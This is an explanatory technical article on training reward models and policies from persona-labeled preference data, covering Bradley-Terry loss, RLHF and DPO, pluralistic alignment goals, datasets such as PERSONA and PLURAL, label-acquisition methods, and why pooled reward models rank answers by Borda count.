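# Reward modeling of persona-labeled preferences without averaging them away

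## Persona-labeled comparisons, reward models and trained policies

Developers of chat assistants start with a language model that can continue any text, teach it to answer questions, and then refine its answers with preference data, which records which of two answers someone liked better. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters supply these comparisons. Language models now supply many of them. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong model picks the preferred and rejected answers in most of the popular datasets for one widely used family of training methods.

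A developer can also give an AI judge a persona, which is a description of a real or invented person, and ask which answer that person would prefer. In *Drift* (2025), a work on personalizing language models, GPT-4 scored answers under separate instructions for each of ten personas, with an average of 7,642 questions per persona. Each judgment like this has a label showing whose preference it represents, which older preference datasets mostly lack.

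Personas disagree, but the usual training recipe doesn't use the persona label. If a developer merges everyone's choices into one score, the disagreement can average out. Several methods are meant to preserve it. The important question for each is whether it produces an assistant that serves a wider range of views or only improves preference prediction.

### One comparison

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), a collection of synthetic people and their preferences, prints one profile in full. It describes a 73-year-old woman, a retired manager born in the Philippines and now a US citizen, who votes Democrat, gardens and likes the outdoors. Suppose an AI judge receives this profile and the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?", an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). The resulting record could look like this (the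 answers and the verdict are invented).

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Persona, $p$ | Woman, 73, retired manager, born in the Philippines, Democrat, outdoorsy gardener |
| Prompt, $x$ | Should the city expand car-free streets? |
| Preferred answer, $y_w$ | Yes. Close many more streets to cars; people walk more and the air gets cleaner. |
| Rejected answer, $y_l$ | Yes, but exempt deliveries and residents who have trouble walking. |

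This is a persona-labeled comparison. If the judge is given a delivery driver's profile instead, it may well reverse the verdict. The two records would then differ only in the persona and the order of the answers, and without the persona column they would contradict each other.

### From choices to scores

A reward model turns such records into numbers. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

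$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing this loss, averaged over the dataset $D$:

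$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, the record contributes a loss of about 0.13. If it scores that answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the right order. Developers then measure the model's reward accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

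Neither formula includes the persona, so a reward model of this kind can only represent differences between the retiree's and the driver's preferences as noise around a shared preference.

Comparisons also don't show how much one persona cares relative to another. Only differences in score affect the loss, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift doesn't change the best policy either. Between people, however, the missing information matters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out that learned rewards can end up on very different scales for different users. A four-point gap for the retiree and a two-point gap for the driver don't show that the retiree cares twice as much about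 car-free streets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wide gap means that someone chooses consistently, which doesn't necessarily mean they care a lot. Adding up rewards across personas therefore needs a further justification that the comparisons can't provide.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

A reward model only grades answers. The language model that writes them is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. Developers train the policy in two main ways.

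On the reinforcement learning route, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the drift. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even where drifting would earn more reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may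 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ simply makes the probabilities sum to one. It is worth putting numbers into this. Say the starting model is equally likely to give either answer in the table, and the reward puts the first answer one point ahead. That lead corresponds to a 73% preference. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy also favors that answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure rises to 88%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds reach roughly 22,000 to 1. A mild preference has become a rule, although the reward model is the same in all three cases.

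The penalty also protects variety only weakly. Suppose one in ten of the starting model's answers supports keeping the streets open to cars. A policy that drops this position but keeps the relative frequencies of all other answers has a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105. At $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting penalty is about 0.01 reward points. If the reward for that position is just 0.3 points lower than for all the others, only about one in 180 of the best policy's answers supports it.

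Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\left( Z(x)\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right)$$

Nobody can easily compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy:

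$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The policy generates no answers during training. It also serves as a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so researchers can compute its reward accuracy as they would any other reward model's.

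Lambert places reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO in controlled comparisons, but leading developers still use DPO and its relatives because they are much simpler. One weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between two answers, and training often lowers the probability of both, with the rejected answer's falling more steeply. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that no persona judged.

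Reinforcement learning uses a separate reward model, which can take in information about a persona and which researchers can test by itself. DPO has no separate reward model, so either the policy must take in that information directly or each group needs its own policy. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons, then used DPO to train a separate policy for each of five countries.

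### What to do with the persona label

Once the label is available, a developer has roughly five options:

- Drop it and train a pooled reward model on all the comparisons together, which amounts to the single universal reward that Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as typical of RLHF.
- Train a model for each group or each kind of preference, and perhaps merge the parameters of the finished models, as *Personalized Soups* (2023) proposes.
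- Infer a latent variable, an unobserved vector that stands for a persona's tastes, from some of that persona's choices.
- Learn a set of base scores that all personas share and give each persona its own weights, so that $r_p(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_p^j\,\phi^j(x,y)$ in the formulation of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025).
- Write the persona's description into the text that the reward model reads, next to the prompt and the answer.

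A conditional reward model receives information about the persona as a vector, weights or text, so it can score the same answer high for the retiree and low for the driver.

### What "a wider range of views" can mean

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026, keep this distinction and add that anyone who claims success should name the people whose judgments define it. In their example, 50% of a hypothetical city's residents want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars.

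Steerability is how faithfully a policy follows a stated persona or perspective, such as a country, a school of philosophy or a single value. A steerable policy told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility argues coherently from that priority. A changed answer is not enough to show steerability. Suppose a policy learns that the user is over 70 and switches to defending car access, but the city's older residents split the same way as everyone else. The policy has responded to the persona but moved away from the views of the people it describes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose measuring how far the answers are from independent human evidence, with and without the stated perspective, and counting only the reduction in distance. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same concern about stereotypes and ask who decides which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

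Viewpoint coverage, or Overton pluralism, is the share of people's views that appear in the policy's answer. In the example, a single reply would lay out all three positions. Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A policy can easily inflate coverage by listing more views, so Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the listed views that people support. A reply that lists broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and a ban on all private cars, which no resident wants, would score two thirds on both measures. A badly chosen range of acceptable views also produces false balance, where a fringe claim gets the same standing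 as a well-supported one.

Distributional match compares frequencies. If the policy is asked the same question many times, it should favor broad expansion in about half of its replies, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20%. This suits a model that simulates a survey. It is a more doubtful goal for an assistant, because matching the distribution also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes: a model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it half the time.

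A policy can meet one of these goals and miss the others. A policy that states all three positions in every reply has full coverage but no 50/30/20 split, and it may fail to follow a request to argue from one perspective. A policy with exactly the right split shows only one position to a resident who asks once. A policy that can argue any side on request may still give the broad expansion position to everyone who doesn't request a side.

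A model can match the overall distribution of preferences perfectly and still be badly wrong about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates correctly predicts 50% overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Agarwal and colleagues report that their training data brought policies up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' cultural profiles than strong baselines. They averaged each policy's scores on nine cultural dimensions and compared the averages with published figures for the country. A policy that always answered like the national average would score perfectly on this test, even if it reflected none of the disagreement within the country. The comparisons in the training data preserved much of that disagreement, but the test could not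 detect whether it survived in the trained policies. The result is evidence that policies can be steered toward a country's average, and Agarwal and colleagues claim little more than that the data contain a signal a model can learn.

Predicting an individual's taste is a fourth goal, and sources differ somewhat on how to classify it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a form of steerability because the model follows one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem because accuracy about individuals does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Both positions seem defensible for a policy that adapts its answers to a user. For a reward model, it is hard to avoid separating personalization from steerability, because reward accuracy concerns a choice between two finished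 answers, and Castricato and colleagues caution that predicting people's choices accurately does not necessarily mean writing answers that suit them. A conditional reward model could order all of the retiree's held-out pairs correctly, but if the policy never receives her persona, she will get the same answer about car-free streets as the delivery driver.

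## Where persona labels come from and how accurate they are

A reward model can reach perfect reward accuracy by matching every choice an AI judge made and still be wrong about what the people in the profiles prefer. Whether it is right about them depends largely on where each persona comes from, who writes the two answers in each record, and who picks between them.

### How PERSONA makes a comparison

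Census tables give totals for each attribute but show little about which attributes occur together. Castricato and colleagues therefore sampled from the US Census Bureau's microdata, which are survey records of individual people. They added personality traits according to published frequencies and took values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-picked list. GPT-4 removed the profiles that contradicted themselves, about 8.5% of the total, and wrote the open-ended parts. This produced 1,586 personas with up to 33 attributes each. They include the retiree from the car-free streets example and a ten-year-old who likes drawing and is too young to have political views. Each profile combines census data with hobbies and habits from other sources, so there is no real person who could be asked what the retiree prefers.

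The questions come from PRISM, a dataset in which people around the world talked to language models and rated the replies. Castricato and colleagues started with 8,011 prompts and dropped any that had no question mark, had fewer than five words, or were rated by GPT-4 as unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868. They then matched personas and questions at random, because PRISM's participants had chosen their own topics. A model trained on such data could learn which kind of person usually raises a topic and simply repeat that group's opinion.

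A pair then takes four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the question without seeing the persona.
2. GPT-4 reads the persona and lists what that person would and wouldn't like about the answer.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer to suit the persona, without mentioning any of the persona's attributes.
4. The dataset records the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected.

The preference labels assume that the persona prefers the rewrite, and nobody compares the two answers at any point in this process. Castricato and colleagues tested this assumption afterwards by asking GPT-4 to play the persona and choose, and it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. Every persona has 200 pairs: 100 for training, 50 for testing on other questions from the training pool, and 50 for testing on questions that appear in no persona's training data. The total is 317,200 pairs.

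The usual way to get two answers is to sample twice from the same model. Castricato and colleagues expected this to produce too little variety, because the strong models available had already gone through RLHF. They rewrote answers for a persona instead, which all but guarantees that the two answers differ.

### Getting the label right without the persona

The same design creates a shortcut, although this is an inference from how the pairs are made, and Castricato and colleagues do not report it. The rejected answer is always the one GPT-4 wrote without the persona, so a reward model that learns to tell rewrites from first drafts can predict nearly every label without using the profile. The rewrite instructions make this easier by stating that the persona prefers short answers and requiring fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 complied, picking the shorter answer would get every pair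 right.

The pairs also never compare one persona's rewrite with another's, even though the retiree's may call for closing more streets and the delivery driver's for keeping them open. Each persona receives 150 of the 3,000 training questions, so about 79 personas share any given question, and the answer written without a persona loses in all 79 cases. High reward accuracy on PERSONA is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned which persona prefers which answer. A developer could check by giving the model the wrong persona's profile; if accuracy barely drops, the model wasn't using the profile.

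The alternative is to have many personas judge the same pair, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* does when it relabels PRISM prompts. Suppose 100 personas compare the two answers about car-free streets and 70 prefer the first. A reward model that isn't given the persona has to rank the answers the same way for everyone, so it can predict at most 70 of the choices correctly. Any accuracy above 70% has to come from information about the persona. However, the two answers must differ in some way that divides the personas, and two drafts from the same model may not. A developer could combine the two designs with rewrites already in PERSONA, by pairing the retiree's with the driver's and having a judge choose once as the retiree and once as the driver.

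### Checking the judge

Castricato and colleagues compared AI judges with people who were given the same task. They recruited 80 participants and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant read one profile and chose between two answers to each of 10 questions. The researchers took the majority choice of three participants and kept the fourth as a spare. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

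$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching choices and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. GPT-4's kappa with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to matching choices on 80% to 90% of questions. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with the participants more closely than GPT-4 did.

The participants were also imitating the personas. Their instructions told them to choose as the described person would, regardless of their own preferences, and warned that this person might not exist. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 and a group of online workers make similar predictions about what, say, a retired Filipino-American gardener would like. Shared stereotypes raise kappa just as much as real insight does. When personas are invented, a check can measure little more than this agreement.

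Castricato and colleagues had several language models answer questions without the persona, then asked a judge whether each answer needed changes to suit the persona. Only about 5% of the answers needed none. Generic answers may suit almost nobody, or a judge that has just read a long profile may find something to change even in an answer that fits.

Different AI judges also disagree about the same personas. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three large models, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to predict the labels in Roleplay, a set of synthetic personas and AI-labeled comparisons from the personalization method FSPO. The models' majority vote matched the dataset's label in about 81% of comparisons, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, matched it in about 77%. Because the dataset's labels also come from a model, we can't tell which side is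 wrong in the remaining fifth. But the disagreement shows that a label can depend on the choice of judge as well as on the persona, and a reward model trained on the labels will learn both.

### Starting from survey answers

One remedy is to start from what real people said. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, dropping those about personal habits and matters of fact, such as whether elections are fair. The 100 respondents they sampled per country match that country's mix of sex, age and education.

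For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model read the person's demographic details and survey answers. It then wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one piece of advice that follows from the survey answers and one that goes against them. A second step expanded each piece of advice into a full-length reply. In one record, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it.

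This removes much of PERSONA's shortcut. Both replies argue firmly for a position and go through the same expansion step, so the preferred one shouldn't stand out by its style. A respondent with the opposite view of strikes would get a similar dilemma with the preference reversed. But each pair still has only one respondent's label.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found that 98% fit the survey answers. They also tested how much information the conversion preserves, using 500 respondents from five countries. A simple classifier correctly identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing. These checks all compare the records with the survey, so they don't establish that the respondent would choose the "preferred" reply. For example, someone who disapproves of unofficial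 strikes in general might feel differently after two accidents in a month.

To test whether the survey answers matter, Agarwal and colleagues ran the same procedure on PersonaHub, a large collection of invented personas. They took the roughly 1,300 personas whose descriptions contain "india" and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 of the resulting records and another on 5,000 PLURAL records from India. They measured error as the policy's average distance from India's published cultural profile, on a scale from 1 to 7.

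| Training data | Error | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 records | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 records | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all records from India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With the same amount of data, the survey-based records reduced the error more than twice as much. The experiment covers only one country, though, and the two datasets differ in the people they represent as well as in the answers. PLURAL's respondents are a representative sample of Indians, while the PersonaHub personas only have the word "Indian" somewhere in their description. Some of PLURAL's advantage may therefore come from its better sample rather than from the answers people gave.

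Human evaluators also noticed a difference. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 people compared replies from the PLURAL-trained policies with replies from the original model. The estimated probability that they would pick the trained policy's reply as more typical of the country's values was 66%. In Brazil it was 58%, too close to chance to count as a clear effect. Agarwal and colleagues chose the 36 prompts where automatic scores differed most, so differences were easier to see than they would be in ordinary use. The evaluators also said which reply matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues considered the sample too small to draw conclusions from those answers.

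The trained policies did not fully reflect the better labels. The published profiles of the five countries differ by 0.494 points on average, while those of the five trained policies differ by only 0.089, about 18% as much. Training by imitation on the preferred replies alone, instead of with DPO, raised this to as much as 30%. Some of the loss therefore comes from DPO, which did not reproduce differences between countries that are present in the records.

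### Inferring labels from consistency

Surveys only cover questions that someone has already asked. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to recover a group's labels without asking anyone. Each persona is a group of people, such as the inhabitants of one of 13 countries, US Democrats, Republicans or independents, or people who like a certain style of conversation.

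The idea is that opinions hang together, so someone's position on one issue makes some positions on other issues more likely. The method starts with random labels for a list of claims, for example that most Republicans would give a certain answer to a survey question. A base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, then estimates how predictable each label is from all the others. The search looks for the set of labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with the highest total:

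$$\sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the claim and $y_i$ says whether it is true of the group. At each step the search proposes a change and usually keeps it if the total rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the total, so that it doesn't get stuck with the first consistent set it finds.

Mahbub and colleagues did not train a reward model or a policy on these labels. They put them into the prompt of a chat model as examples and asked the model to predict the group's view on new questions. For comparison they used the true labels, meaning the majority answer in each group. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

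| Groups | Accuracy with inferred examples | Accuracy with true examples | Correct inferred labels, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% | 72–89% |
| US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% | 76–90% |
| Conversational style | 78.7% | 79.2% | 58–86% |

Although many of the inferred examples were wrong, they did about as well as the true ones. In a fourth test, the chat model wrote free-form answers for political groups, and an AI judge rated how well the answers represented each group. The scores were 4.29 and 4.44 out of 5.

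Mahbub and colleagues attribute this to consistency. They altered the inferred labels so that the same share remained correct but the set fit together less well. For the 13 countries, they describe the altered examples as no better than none. But their breakdown shows 63.9% without examples, 67.0% with the altered labels and 71.7% with the inferred ones. Consistency seems to add about five percentage points there, and moderately accurate labels help somewhat even when they fit together less well.

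Such labels may not be good enough to train a reward model. A chat model can use a few examples as a hint about the group and fill in the rest from its earlier training. A reward model trained on the labels would learn to reproduce them, including the 42% that were wrong for people who like scholarly, nuanced conversation. Searching for consistency may also favor opinions that fit a simple pattern. About 90% of the inferred labels were right for Democrats and Republicans, but only 76% for independents, who don't follow either party's line. And since the target is the majority answer, each country has one label per question, so any disagreement among Nigerians, for example, is lost before training begins.

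A few human labels can help where the inferred ones are weak. Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, and reran the search with four true labels fixed for each, on the questions where the inferred labels were least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. The figures were 76% and 61% for Britain, and 61% and 54% for Indonesia. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method is less accurate for populations that are rare in the training text. That could explain the result for Nigeria, but it is hard to believe for Britain. The experiment also used a single random seed, so the exact gains may not replicate.

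### Deciding whose comparisons need a human label

If labels are worse for some personas than for others, a developer with a limited budget has to decide whose comparisons to send to humans. Ding and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem and call their solution Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA).

They consider $N$ personas and $M$ questions, with two fixed answers for every combination. A small model estimates the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that persona $i$ prefers the first answer to question $j$. Buying a label reveals the actual choice $Y_{ij}$, which is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. If $S$ is the set of purchased labels, the supervision utility of persona $i$ is

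$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j:\,(i,j)\notin S} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\big]$$

The squared error of a predicted label measures how accurately the training data represent that persona. For example, if the small model gives the delivery driver an 80% chance of preferring the first answer, the squared error is 0.04 when he does prefer it and 0.64 when he doesn't. Once the developer buys the driver's actual label, the error is zero.

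The next step is to combine the utilities of all personas into one number, the welfare:

$$J(S) = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\big(U_i(S) + \varepsilon\big)^{\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0$ this would divide by zero, so the welfare there is the weighted sum of $\log(U_i(S) + \varepsilon)$ instead.

Two settings determine whom the developer favors. An improvement counts the same for every persona when $\rho = 1$, and lowering $\rho$ makes it count more for personas whose data are still poor. The weights $w_i$ make members of a chosen target group count $\gamma$ times as much as everyone else. The developer of an educational assistant, for instance, might give extra weight to students who like to be guided by questions. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.5, keeps the formula well defined and weakens the priority for badly represented personas.

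Nobody knows the error of a prediction before buying the label, so Ding and colleagues estimate it. They average the predictions of the three large models into $\hat\mu_{ij}$ and treat that as the true probability. The expected error is then

$$s_{ij} = (\hat p_{ij} - \hat\mu_{ij})^2 + \hat\mu_{ij}(1 - \hat\mu_{ij})$$

The first term is large when the small model's output contradicts those of the large models, and the second is large when the large models are uncertain. In the experiments, the first term accounted for nearly all of the average improvement.

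WAPA then buys labels one at a time. It picks the comparison that raises estimated welfare most, updates that persona's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. The gain from one label is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times \big(\hat U_i(S) + \varepsilon\big)^{\rho - 1}$$

With $\rho = -5$, a persona whose utility is 0.80 gets about 1.56 times the priority of one at 0.90. Setting $\gamma = 2$ doubles the priority of personas in the target group. A target-group persona therefore has higher priority than an equally uncertain outsider at 0.80 until its utility reaches about 0.96.

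Picking the best label at each step gives the best possible overall result here, though it often gives a poor one in similar problems. The rule labels each persona's most uncertain comparisons first, and the persona's utility only rises, so each further label for the same persona is worth less than the last. The rule therefore never misses a valuable label because a less valuable one comes before it. However, the proof concerns estimated welfare, and if the three large models make the same mistake about a persona, the rule will optimize for that mistake.

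Ding and colleagues tested the effect on policies with four Roleplay collections, named after Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. They trained Qwen3-4B with DPO and put the persona's description in the prompt. One policy learned only from the small model's predictions and another only from the dataset's labels. A third learned from the 20% of the dataset's labels that WAPA chose, plus predictions for the rest, and recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between the first two.

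A model produced the "human" labels in this experiment for invented personas, and "buying" a label meant revealing one that already existed. The result shows that a well-chosen fifth of one AI's labels can largely make up for the errors of a weaker AI. The experiment did not test whether the same holds for people's actual choices.

The difference that WAPA recovers is also small. For new questions to the African collection's personas, average utility was 83.4% with predictions alone, 84.8% with WAPA and 85.0% with all of the dataset's labels. Choosing 20% of the labels at random gave 84.1%. WAPA raised the policy's reward accuracy from 75.2% to 77.6%. When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on two collections, WAPA improved average utility by more percentage points than it had with Qwen3-4B, but recovered only 29% to 33% of the difference, because the full set of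 labels helped Llama far more. The 75% to 86% recovered with Qwen3-4B therefore depends partly on the model.

Favoring a group when buying labels had surprisingly little effect on the policy. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas directed over a third of the budget to them and raised the quality of their data by 9 to 10 percentage points. But in the two collections where Ding and colleagues went on to train a policy on this data, the policy predicted the group's preferences very slightly worse than with equal weights.

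Thirteen people also ranked free-form answers from four policies by how well they suited the persona. WAPA had an average rank of 2.30, about the same as the policy trained on all labels (2.31) and better than random selection (2.75). The policy trained on all labels ranked first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27% for WAPA. This was a small exploratory study of 96 selected cases, and the raters were judging on behalf of someone else, as in the PERSONA study.

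Real people appear only in the experiments on acquiring labels. Ding and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to US opinion polls, with 3,130 respondents who each answered 30 questions, but trained no policy on it. With equal weights and a 20% budget, WAPA raised average utility from 42–44% to 58–60%, compared with 54–55% for random selection, so the rule does find useful labels among real answers. But the starting utility was low. These questions have three to five options, and a predictor that gave every option equal probability would score 60–67% by the same formula. The small model started below that because its predictions about real respondents were confident and often wrong. On the invented personas of Roleplay, the same model scored 81–82%, where equal probabilities would give 75%.

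## What one reward model learns from personas that disagree

Even if the labels accurately show what each persona would choose, a developer can still lose the disagreement by dropping the persona column and training one reward model on all the records. The model then learns an average of the personas' choices, which can favor a different answer than an average of their rewards or a majority vote would.

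### An average of choices

Take one pair of answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $w_p$ be the share of this pair's comparisons that come from persona $p$, and let $P_p$ be the probability that this persona prefers $y_1$. Over all the records, $y_1$ wins with frequency

$$q = \sum_p w_p\, P_p(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

If $d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is the difference between the two rewards, the expected Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

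$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\,q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = q$. At that point, the pooled model's predicted probability is the weighted average of the personas' choice probabilities. If 60% of personas always choose $y_1$ and 40% never do, $q$ is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if every persona chooses $y_1$ six times out of ten, so the two populations produce the same reward model.

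Each persona's weight comes from its share of the dataset, so a persona with twice as many comparisons counts double. A developer who wants the average of a real population has to sample the personas in that population's proportions or reweight their records.

Averaging choices also discounts strong preferences. Suppose the retiree's reward for closing more streets is four points above her reward for the alternative, while the delivery driver's is two points below. Averaging their rewards gives closing more streets a one-point lead. But their probabilities of choosing it are 98% and 12%, which average to 55%, equivalent to a lead of only 0.2 points. If the retiree's lead doubled to eight points, the average probability would rise by less than one percentage point.

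### Why the compromise wins

With three or more answers, there is usually no set of scores that reproduces all the average probabilities at once. Consider three answers to the question about car-free streets, with invented numbers:

- A: expand them broadly.
- B: expand them, with exemptions.
- C: keep current access for cars.

Suppose 60% of personas rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, for a total of 1.2. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for a total of 1.4. C beats A in 40% and never beats B, for a total of 0.4. B has the highest total, so the pooled model ranks it first, even though 60% of personas prefer A to B.

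*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other answers. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

To see why, consider what happens to one answer's score during training. Raising it raises the answer's predicted win rate against every rival. The loss reaches its minimum when, for each answer $y$, the predicted win rates add up to the recorded ones:

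$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

B must have a higher score than A. If A's score were at least as high as B's, A's predicted win rate against C would be at least as high as B's, and A would win at least half of its predicted comparisons with B. A's predicted total would then be at least as high as B's, but the recorded totals are 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B.

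Solving these equations for the example gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Personas who prefer the first answer | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, yet each answer's total is exactly right. The pooled model ranks the answers B, A, C, which gives it a reward accuracy of 67%. The best possible accuracy is higher, since the ranking A, B, C would agree with 73% of the choices.

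The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. They describe Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, which suits compromises like B. The usual criticism is that it also favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

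### Who gets to be a candidate

If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins 60 to 40. No persona ranks C first, but including it changes the winner because all of B's advantage comes from beating C more reliably than A does.

So the result depends on which answers the starting model writes. If the two answers in each comparison are independent draws, B wins only when C appears more than half as often as each of the other two. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers. Ten more wordings of "keep current access" would give the developer no new information about the personas, but they would help B. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody has to choose how to measure that resemblance.

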